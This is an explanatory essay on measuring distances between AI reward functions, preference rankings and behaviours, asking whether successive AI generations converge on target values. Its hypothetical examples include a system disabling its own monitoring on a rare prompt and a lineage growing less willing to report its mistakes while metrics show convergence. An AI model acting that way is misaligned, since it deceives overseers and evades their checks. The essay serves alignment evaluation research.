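The usual way to check a learned reward function was to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaved. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a bad reward function can pass this check. If the user ranks three options A, B, C and the agent has learned to rank them A, C, B, the agent correctly chooses A when it is available. When A is unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's last choice. The paper proposes a distance that can be computed without training a policy, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

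EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. If shaping gives state s a potential of 5, the reward for each step out of s falls by 5. The average reward for those steps also falls by 5, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove the potential of s′ and any constant.

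The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions over a chosen sample of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so this stage needs no separate step to normalise the rewards.

Gleave and his co-authors proved a bound on the regret from following the best policy for R_B when R_A is the true standard:

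regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of R_A, and K is larger when the sample under-represents the steps that the two optimal policies take. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, so the bound weakens quickly as worlds get larger.

They also tested EPIC in a simulated maze, computing distances from a sample of steps taken by moving at random. Two learned reward functions were about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, and policies trained on them had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true rewards. Two others were 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, and their policies had average returns of about −27 and −31.

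A reward function called Mirage was designed to try to break the method. It matches the true reward function except near a single hard-to-reach spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30. Yet Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward function was only 0.017 when measured on steps from random movement and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, because neither went near the spot very often. A mixture of the two kinds of movement gave 0.40. An evaluator who sampled only the steps of well-behaved systems would have judged Mirage almost identical to the true reward function.

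### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages include impossible steps, because it draws the states before and after each step independently. This is deliberate, since a step that is impossible in training may become possible later. But a reward function learned from data was not trained on such steps, so its values for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly possible. For learned reward functions in two simulated settings, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

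DARD still depends on rewards for some impossible steps. Skalse and his co-authors describe a world with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. They compare two reward functions that give 0 for every step in the cycle and differ only on steps that never happen. All policies are equally good under both functions, but the DARD distance between the functions is positive. Skalse and his co-authors also object to EPIC's regret bound because it scales with the size of the rewards rather than with the difference between the best and worst policies. If an agent can affect only one point of its return, it can lose at most that point, however large the rewards are.

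Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. Each member of the family works in three steps.

1. Choose one representative for all reward functions that differ by shaping and S′-redistribution. One method is to fix a reference policy and replace the reward for each action with how much better or worse the action is than following that policy.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero, so that scale no longer matters.
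3. Measure the distance between the results with a norm, or with something bilipschitz equivalent to one.

The robot from the earlier example now has a reference policy that always walks toward the desk. Under the original rewards, the hall is worth 10 and the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both forward steps match the reference policy and get 0, while turning back from the hall gets 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Under the shaped rewards, the hall is worth 5 and the door is still worth 9, so turning back gets −5 + 0.9 × 9 − 5, which is also −1.9. Both lists become (0, 0, −1.9), and dividing by the length gives (0, 0, −1). The distance between them is 0, as it should be.

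STARC distances have two properties that the theory calls soundness and completeness. (This completeness has nothing to do with the completeness of a space in Banach's theorem.) A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

whenever policy π₂ ranks at least as high as π₁ under R₂. The left-hand side is what an agent loses by the standard of R₁ when it moves from π₁ to π₂ on the advice of R₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. If U were 5, a distance of 0.01 would guarantee a loss of at most 5% of that gap.

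A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some move of this kind loses at least L times the same gap times d. It must also be zero between any two reward functions under which all policies do equally well. Soundness bounds the worst-case regret from above and completeness bounds it from below, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

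Skalse and his co-authors prove that every STARC distance has both properties and that any two distances with both are bilipschitz equivalent. They call this "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. Their result gives a defender of a contraction argument a reason to use a STARC distance whatever process is under study, which the converse theorems could not do. If the STARC distance to the target shrinks by a factor k in each generation, so does an upper bound on the worst-case regret.

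But a single generation can contract under one STARC distance and not under another, just as the ordinary and weighted lengths gave different results in the example with a grading bias.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and his co-authors compared the distances using random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They tested 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions and measured how well each correlated with the regret of the best policies. The correlation was 0.778 for the original version of EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norms as these two. Replacing L2 with L1, which adds up absolute differences, raised the STARC distance's correlation to 0.873.

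The choice of norm mattered much more for EPIC. Replacing its L2 norms with versions of the L∞ norm, which depends only on the largest entry, reduced the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, even though the method of removing shaping stayed the same. The new correlation is too weak to be useful, yet an analyst could easily have regarded the change of norm as a technical detail.

A correlation of 0.856 is good enough to say roughly which of two reward functions is closer to the true one. To estimate a contraction factor, though, we need ratios of distances, and a second experiment casts doubt on those. It used Reacher, a simulated robotic arm with continuous states, in which the researchers had to estimate the STARC distance by sampling. They compared the true reward function with four others:

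| Compared with the true reward function | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same function with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A function that also rewards approaching a second target | 1.26 |
| A random function | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true function | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the true distance is 0 in the first row and 2, the maximum, in the last. Skalse and his co-authors suggest that random errors can't cancel out because the calculation sums absolute values. They note that this does little harm if one only wants to rank reward functions.

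Noise in distance estimates seriously weakens a contraction argument because it can hide most of the contraction. As a rough illustration, suppose noise adds 0.9² to every squared distance. If the true distance between two lineages halves from 0.4 to 0.2, the estimate falls only from 0.98 to 0.92, so a process with a contraction factor of 0.5 seems to have a factor of 0.94. Once the true distance is very small, the estimate stays near 0.9 whether or not the lineages keep converging.

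### The jump near indifference

Dividing by length causes a different problem when preferences are very weak, because a tiny change in utilities can then produce a large distance. Suppose two agents have utilities (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001) for three outcomes. Both are almost indifferent, and the raw L2 distance between them is 0.0014. Subtracting the mean from each list to remove the constant, and then dividing by the length, gives about (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). These are 1.73 apart on a scale where the maximum is 2.

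Any distance that ignores scale must be discontinuous at the zero reward function, unless it is zero everywhere. If a distance ignores scale, the distance from εR to the zero reward function is the same for every positive ε. If it is also continuous, that distance must approach 0 as ε shrinks, so it must equal 0 for every ε. Every reward function is then at distance zero from the zero reward function and, by the triangle inequality, from every other reward function. Gleave and colleagues found the same problem when they considered measuring the distance between two classes of equivalent reward functions by their nearest members. That distance is always zero, because every class contains reward functions arbitrarily close to the zero reward function.

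Skalse and Abate handle the zero reward function as a special case. Their standard STARC distance runs from 0 to 1, and the zero function is exactly 0.5 from every reward function that expresses any preference. Suppose developers want a system to be indifferent about some matter, and the strength of an unwanted preference halves with each generation. The distance to the target would be 0.5 in every generation, however weak the preference became.

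Whether this is a mistake depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. A perfect maximiser with a preference of 0.001 and nothing else at stake acts like one with a preference of 1000, so the scale-free distance is correct for this agent. A noisier agent might choose each option with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, a version of the Boltzmann-rational model that Skalse and Abate also study. If two options differ in reward by 2, this agent picks the better one with odds of about 7.4 to 1. Halving every reward lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1, and after ten halvings the agent chooses almost at random. For agents like this, the halving process does bring lineages together, but only by making their behaviour random.

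### Finite and known worlds

The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed environment. One can compute an estimate outside those limits, as Reacher shows, but the guarantees are proved only within them. The fixed environment is the bigger problem for a sequence of generations, because STARC distance depends on the environment. The two agents that agree on A but disagree about B and C have a STARC distance of zero in a world where nobody can reach B or C. If a later generation can reach them, the distance becomes positive, although neither reward function has changed. Skalse and his co-authors don't see this as a serious limitation, because developers can use samples from whatever environment they want to evaluate. That is a fair reply when the environment is available, but a contraction argument has to cover generations that will act in situations no one has sampled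 yet.

EPIC avoids this dependence but has weaker guarantees. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because, as Gleave et al. note, no distance between reward functions can put a lower bound on regret in every environment. In some environments actions have no effect, so regret is always zero.

Even a known environment may be hard to sample well. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a 10-by-10 grid. There are at least 10,000 possible pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. They argue that EPIC and DARD are very sensitive to the missing pairs. They also object that STARC's better versions need to estimate the value of following a policy, which can take about as much computation as the policy training that these distances were supposed to avoid. Their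 own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the first stage to cope with patchy samples. In tests ranging from grids to the video game StarCraft II, it was better than earlier distances at telling whether two reward functions came from the same agent.

### Reward functions that a language model revises

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances over a real sequence of revisions. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as code for a simulated robot, a training program trains policies on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. Each task has a reference reward function, which the researchers withheld from the model. They ran four methods for five rounds on 14 tasks, ten times each, and measured the EPIC distance between the best reward function in each round and the reference.

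From the first round, the model's reward functions were much closer to the reference than random ones were. On ten tasks with a robotic arm, three methods produced reward functions about 0.2 from the reference and the fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random ones. But over further rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by up to 0.06. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On the other four tasks, the distance rose for two methods, stayed the same for one and fell for one.

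Distance from the reference also had almost no correlation with the trained policies' score rank (−0.08 on the first group of tasks and +0.08 on the second). In Gleave's maze, by contrast, the closest learned reward functions produced the best policies. One possible reason is that EPIC ignores shaping, which doesn't change the best policy but can make it much easier to find. With limited training, two reward functions at distance zero from each other may produce robots that behave very differently. The researchers also sampled steps only from competent policies, and Mirage showed how much such a sample can miss.

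This result shows that a process can keep improving by one measure while a principled distance stays flat or grows. It doesn't refute a contraction argument, because these revisions aren't generations of AI systems with values of their own, and the model's task wasn't to recover the reference. The reference was also a poor statement of what people wanted. Nine learned policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

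### Systems without a reward function

Other recent work uses these distances where the true rewards are already known. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training method reduced the EPIC distance between reward models based on vision-language models and the true rewards in every environment tested. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that contain the true rewards, but no such dataset exists for human values.

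A language model doesn't come with a reward function to put into the formulas either. Developers often train one with a reward model, a network that scores its answers, but the reward model describes what training encouraged, which may not be what the trained system came to favour. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate stress that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that any inference depends on an assumption about how the agent's goals lead to its actions. They think that assumption will never be completely right for people.

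Two agents can make the same choices even when their utilities are far apart. Suppose one agent has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and another has 1, 0 and 0.9. Both always choose A when it is available. After centring and scaling, their utilities are 1.63 apart out of a possible 2, but an observer who has only seen them choose A can't tell whether the distance is 1.63 or zero.

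## Distances between preference rankings

A preference ranking lists outcomes from best to worst and leaves out how much better one is than the next. This avoids the arbitrary numbers in reward functions, since multiplying an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change their order. Statisticians and voting theorists settled on a standard distance between rankings long before anyone compared AI systems, so someone who uses it to defend a contraction argument can't have tailored it to the process the argument is about.

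### Counting reversed pairs

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes whose order differs between them. It is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent outcomes needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, the distance between ABC and CAB is 2, because the order of A and C differs, as does the order of B and C. With n outcomes, the largest possible distance is n(n − 1)/2, which is the distance between a ranking and its reverse.

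The statistician Maurice Kendall published the measure in 1938, and in 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny derived a version of it from five axioms. Kemeny's version also covers ties and counts each reversed pair twice. His axioms are:

- The distance is a metric.
- If one ranking lies between two others, meaning that it agrees with both wherever they agree, the distances along the way add up (betweenness).
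- Renaming the outcomes changes no distance (neutrality).
- The smallest positive distance is 1.
- Outcomes at the top or bottom that both rankings put in the same order make no difference.

*A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) proves that the last axiom follows from the other four. The proof also shows why a swap at the top of a ranking must count the same as one at the bottom. Suppose three neighbouring outcomes change from xyz to zyx. One route swaps the upper two, then the lower two, then the upper two again. The other swaps the lower two, then the upper two, then the lower two again. Neutrality implies that every upper swap adds the same distance u and every lower swap adds the same distance l. Betweenness implies that both routes add up to the same total distance, so 2u + l = 2l + u, and therefore u = l.

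This equality is a problem when some outcomes matter far more than others. Suppose a human overseer has this ranking:

1. A free bicycle
2. A free kayak
3. A day without electricity
4. A war that kills a million people
5. A pandemic that kills a billion people

One AI system's ranking differs from the overseer's only in the order of the bicycle and the kayak, and another's differs only in the order of the war and the pandemic. Both rankings are at Kendall distance 1 from the overseer's, although the second system would accept the pandemic to prevent the war.

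Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, object to equal counting for a different reason, which is that swaps near the top affect more choices. Their top-difference distance considers every menu, or set of available outcomes. For each menu S, let M(S, P) be the options that an agent with preferences P might choose, meaning those that nothing else on the menu beats. The distance between P and Q is

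D(P, Q) = Σ |M(S, P) Δ M(S, Q)|,

where the sum runs over all menus and Δ picks out the options that only one of the two agents might choose. In the example, the bicycle and kayak appear together on eight menus and are the best options on all of them, so swapping them gives a distance of 16. Swapping the war and the pandemic changes the choice only when there is no other option, which gives a distance of 2.

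This is a worse measure of harm than the Kendall distance, because it puts the system with the dangerous swap eight times closer to the overseer than the system with the harmless swap. Nishimura and Ok also allow outcomes to have different weights. The dangerous swap counts for more than the harmless one if the two catastrophes together weigh more than eight times as much as the bicycle and kayak together, but someone has to choose those weights.

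### Why strict rankings cannot contract gradually

Suppose a transmission map T turns every strict ranking (one without ties) into another strict ranking and is a contraction in Kendall distance with some factor k below 1.

1. Two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours are at distance 1, so their successors are at most k apart.
2. Kendall distances are whole numbers, and the only one that is at most k is 0. The two rankings therefore have the same successor.
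3. Any ranking can reach any other through swaps of neighbours, and no swap along the way changes the successor. All rankings therefore have the same successor.

So the only contractions of strict rankings are constant maps. A constant map takes every lineage to the same final ranking in one generation, even a lineage that starts with reversed values. No process can reduce the distance between every pair of lineages by a fifth in each generation.

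The problem remains for a local contraction, which holds only among rankings within r swaps of the target. Any of these rankings can reach the target through swaps that each bring it closer, so the whole path stays within r swaps and the proof still works. Dividing every distance by the largest possible one also leaves the problem in place, because there is still a smallest positive distance.

Gradual correction is possible without a contraction. Suppose the target is ABC and each generation swaps one pair of neighbours that is in the wrong order. A lineage might go from CBA to BCA, then BAC, then ABC, with errors of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A second lineage that starts one step ahead, at BCA, stays one swap away from the first for two generations before they meet at ABC. The process has a basin of attraction but no contraction factor below 1.

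With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so a defender might reasonably say that one swap is too small to matter and require only that successors be at most kd + 1 swaps apart when their predecessors are d apart. Over many generations, this brings any two lineages to within about 1/(1 − k) swaps of each other, or 5 swaps if k is 0.8. That would be an excellent result unless the lineages still ranked the war and the pandemic in opposite orders.

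### Ways to allow gradual change

One option is to describe a system by a probability distribution over rankings. Suppose each generation keeps its predecessor's distribution with weight 0.8 and gives the remaining 0.2 to the target ranking. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of rankings. Each generation multiplies this distance by 0.8, so a lineage that started with reversed values has about an 11% probability of still having them after ten generations.

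Counting this as close to the target assumes that an 11% chance of reversed values is a small error. It may matter a great deal whether the system draws a new ranking for each decision or one at the start and keeps it. The distribution is also hard to observe. A system that uses ABC half the time and CBA half the time chooses 50–50 between every pair, and so does one that uses all six rankings equally often. The total variation distance between them is 2/3, but no number of choices between pairs could distinguish them.

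Another option is to weight each pair of outcomes and add up the weights of the reversed pairs. A serious disagreement between two predecessors can then become a minor one between their successors. Suppose A–C and B–C have weight 4, and A–B has weight 1. If the successor's ranking is ABC whenever the predecessor prefers A to C, and BAC otherwise, the process is a contraction with factor 1/4 and settles on ABC within two generations.

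However, a contraction of this kind can last no more generations than there are different weights. By the earlier proof, two rankings that differ only on the lightest pairs must have the same successor. If two rankings differ by a swap of the next-lightest weight, their successors can differ only on the lightest pairs, and those differences disappear one generation later. The same reasoning applies to each heavier weight. A contraction that takes ten generations therefore needs at least ten levels of importance, and assigning them brings back the numbers that rankings were supposed to avoid. *Consistent ranking* reports the common observation that the first positions matter more than later ones, but weighting by position in this way would again make the bicycle more important than the pandemic.

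Utilities that measure strength of preference make endless gradual contraction possible, but the strengths must be real and recoverable from the agent's behavior. These utilities also bring back the problem of scale. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred from medical decisions how heavily a language model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. Their method identifies only the ratio of the two weights, not their size. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them struggled to describe the weights that best explained their own decisions.

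Numerical answers may not fit any single utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' answers to different kinds of numerical question fitted one set of dollar values. No model's answers did, and the answers sometimes reversed a model's preference between two offers.

### Whether language models have rankings

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim that AI systems have preferences worth comparing. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, which had to choose one outcome from each pair by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and chose later pairs to be as informative as possible.

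They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that a single ranking by μ, plus noise, explains most of the choices.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Deciding every pair by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version also changed little when the language, wording or labels of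 the questions changed. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) finds survey-based measures of models' cultural alignment unreliable.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and his co-authors tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. They measured similarity by the cosine between two lists of utilities, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. A few extreme outcomes can dominate this measure. Suppose one agent assigns five outcomes utilities of 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −3.8, and another assigns them 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −3.8. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because both strongly dislike the last outcome, but they rank six of the ten pairs of outcomes in opposite order. So models could converge in cosine similarity while their Kendall distance stayed large. The models in the study were not successive generations of one lineage, and agreement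 between them wouldn't show that they were approaching human values.

One experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes closer to measuring a transmission map. A large model simulated the members of a citizens' assembly, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's choices. On pairs held back from training, the smaller model's disagreement with the assembly's majority fell from 26.8% to 9.4%. This disagreement rate is a Kendall distance estimated from a sample of pairs, and it fell to 0.35 times its original value. But the experiment had only one starting point and one round of training. To test for a contraction, researchers would need to train several models with different initial preferences and see whether they move closer to one another.

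In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. They confirmed that more capable models have stronger preferences and fewer cycles, but agreement between models depended on what was being ranked. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and is 1 when the rankings are identical. For types of question, the median correlation across pairs of models was about 0.79. For tasks from different industries, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, with several pairs near zero or slightly negative.

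A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, telling them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to make an effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%. An evaluator who measured only the distance between rankings could therefore miss much of what determines how a system acts. The rankings may still be meaningful, since a conscientious person might also write equally well for any sponsor.

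### Cycles and several rankings in one model

There are roughly 20.7 million triples of 500 outcomes, so even a cycle rate just below 1% could leave some 200,000 cycles. Mazeika and his co-authors treat such inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that the inconsistencies often come from several rankings in the same model.

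Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Tests of seven open-weight models produced more violations than a single ranking with equally noisy outcomes could explain, even with the wording and order of the questions held fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

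The test is less decisive against *Utility Engineering* than it may seem, because its Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. An agent then chooses the first over the second almost always, the second over the third 54% of the time, and the first over the third only 58% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though the agent has only one ranking. But a model of this kind can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete only by chance in a small sample.

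Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of rankings, which often predicted choices better. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For OLMo 3 7B, however, the effective number was 4.9 when it guessed which of two cities was larger and only 2.4 in the car dilemmas. Some of the rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values. Mixtures still matter for measuring distance, because Chawla and colleagues found that two models can look alike on average while the rankings in their mixtures differ.

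The ranking can also depend on the role the prompt gives the model. When Mazeika and his co-authors had a model play American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A report of the distance between two models' rankings is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

### Missing preferences

A ranking must also be complete. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains, completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but not to fail to rank them. The instruction to answer "A" or "B" makes this failure hard to detect. On close pairs, GPT-4o often chose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such pairs as 50–50 made the fitted utilities predict other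 choices better. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes might answer the same way.

A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Suppose a model chooses 50–50 between saving a library and saving a rare species. If it is indifferent, adding a $1,000 donation to the library option should make it choose the library, but if it can't compare the two, the donation may make no difference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study a related problem in people, who may have several strong priorities that conflict. Their model suggests that forcing people to choose can distort the results, and that letting them report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

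Nishimura and Ok designed their top-difference distance to cover incomplete preferences. They compare an agent that ranks four outcomes with a second agent that swaps the second-best and the worst, and with a third that can't compare any of the outcomes. An extension of Kemeny's distance puts both at distance 6 from the first agent. The top-difference distance is 8 for the agent with the swap and 17 for the undecided agent, which might choose anything from any menu.

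They call the measure a semimetric because, like the pseudometrics defined earlier, it can be zero for different preferences. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is at distance zero from one that can't compare any of them, since both might choose anything. Adding improved versions of the outcomes, such as the library with the donation, would make the distance between the two agents positive.

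The top-difference distance doesn't require full transitivity. An agent may prefer x to y and y to z without being able to compare x and z. But its preferences can't contain cycles. If it also preferred z to x, every option on the menu of all three would lose to another, so the agent would have no top choice. Before applying the distance to a language model whose preferences contain even a few cycles, an evaluator would have to discard or reverse some of the model's choices, and the measured distance could depend on which ones.

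## Distances between behaviours

A behavioural distance compares what two systems do, so the evaluator does not first have to work out what each one prefers, as they would to compare rankings. The evaluator chooses a set of situations, such as prompts, records how often each system gives each possible response, and measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. This method can be used to compare systems of any size or architecture, and people too, as long as they can all respond to the same situations.

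### Comparing two sets of responses

Suppose three systems advise users on how much of a £100 bonus to give to charity. They recommend each amount with these probabilities:

| System | £0 | £10 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance, used earlier for distributions over rankings, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0.1 both between A and B and between A and C. It does not reflect that £100 is much further from £0 than £10 is.

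The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It treats probability as a pile of earth and finds the way to reshape one pile into the other with the least work, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Turning A into B means moving 0.1 of the probability by £10, so the distance is £1. Turning A into C means moving 0.1 by £100, so the distance is £10. The calculation requires a distance between individual responses, which is easy to define for sums of money but hard for paragraphs of text. For text, some studies use a text encoder (a network that turns text into a list of numbers) to get this distance.

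The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all responses x. It measures how quickly someone who watches P's responses can tell that they don't come from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. But it isn't a metric, because it depends on the direction. From A to B it is 0.037 and from B to A it is 0.044. From C to A it is infinite, since C sometimes recommends £100 and A never does. It also breaks the triangle inequality. If three systems choose an option 50%, 25% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.14 from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third. Banach's theorem therefore doesn't apply to KL divergence directly. A small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation distance, but A and C show that the reverse is false.

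All three measures depend on what counts as the same response. If two systems refuse a request in different words, the total variation distance between their exact texts is 1. Evaluators usually first sort responses into categories such as refusing and complying. Two systems can be far apart under one set of categories and identical under another.

### Which situations count

Each of these measures compares systems in one situation. To get a single distance between two systems, the evaluator has to combine the results from many situations, and the way they do this often matters more than which measure they choose.

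Suppose two systems respond identically to every prompt except one in a million, where they do completely different things. Their average total variation distance is 0.000001, but their worst-case distance is 1. If the rare prompt gives a system a chance to disable its own monitoring, the worst-case distance is more useful.

An average can also contract while the worst case stays the same. Suppose the two systems start 0.1 apart on every ordinary prompt and 1 apart on the rare one. Each generation halves the ordinary differences and copies the rare behaviour exactly. The average halves almost exactly each generation, falling from 0.1 to about 0.0001 in ten generations, while the worst-case distance stays at 1. A test of 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including the rare prompt.

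Like a STARC distance, the average distance between two systems can change even if neither system does. If a later generation is used where the rare prompt comes up once in every hundred prompts, that distance between the original two systems rises from 0.000001 to 0.01.

Using the worst case instead of the average would probably give a distance close to 1 for every pair of real language models, because any two probably respond in completely different ways to some strange string of text. The measure then wouldn't separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones. It is more useful to take the worst case over a short list of critical situations, or an average that gives those situations extra weight. In the example, counting the rare prompt a million times would raise the average distance to about 0.5. Both methods require the evaluator to know in advance which situations are critical, and Gillen's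 objection to the basin argument was that developers can't test the ones that matter most.

### Noise also brings behaviours together

Even if the evaluator has chosen the right situations, two lineages may converge for a reason unrelated to correction. Suppose a system can either report or hide each mistake it makes. One lineage reports 90% of its mistakes and another reports 30%. Each generation learns from its predecessor's examples, but a fault in the training process replaces the choice in half of those examples with a coin flip.

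| Generation | First lineage reports | Second lineage reports | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 55% | 47.5% | 0.075 |

This is a contraction with factor 0.5, but the first lineage becomes less honest in every generation. The contraction's fixed point is a system that reports its mistakes with probability 0.5.

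The example illustrates the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. A channel is any rule, random or not, whose output depends only on its input. If two distributions P and Q pass through the same channel K, then

TV(K(P), K(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q) and D(K(P)‖K(Q)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

No channel can make two inputs P and Q easier to tell apart, because an observer trying to distinguish them could always have applied the channel themselves. In the example, the KL divergence from the first lineage to the second falls from 0.79 to 0.18 in one generation. But a channel can increase the Wasserstein distance, for example by turning every recommendation of £10 into one of £1,000.

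Copying with noise therefore tends to reduce total variation and KL divergence even when nothing is being corrected, so a fall in either is weak evidence that values are improving. As with the biased process described earlier, a better test is whether a lineage that starts out good stays good. In this example, a lineage that began by reporting every mistake would report only 75% of them after one generation.

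The way evaluators record answers can hide differences too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reduced ten-point survey scales to two options because language models couldn't spread their probabilities reliably over ten. If everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in another answers 5, the total variation distance between their answers is 1, but it drops to 0 if an evaluator merges answers 1 to 5 into "low".

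### Small differences add up in training

Successors can be further apart per response than their predecessors without violating the data-processing inequality. The inequality limits the distance between successors to the distance between the full sets of data they learn from. Those sets may include millions of responses, and a tiny difference per response can become a large one over the whole set.

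Suppose one system reports 51% of its mistakes and another reports 49%, so their total variation distance is 0.02. Each produces 10,000 independent examples for a successor, which learns to always do whatever is more common in them. The first system's successor has about a 98% chance of always reporting its mistakes, and the second's has about a 2% chance. Taking this randomness in training into account, the total variation distance between the successors is about 0.95. The KL divergence shows how the evidence builds up because it adds over independent examples, rising from 0.0008 for one example to 8 for 10,000.

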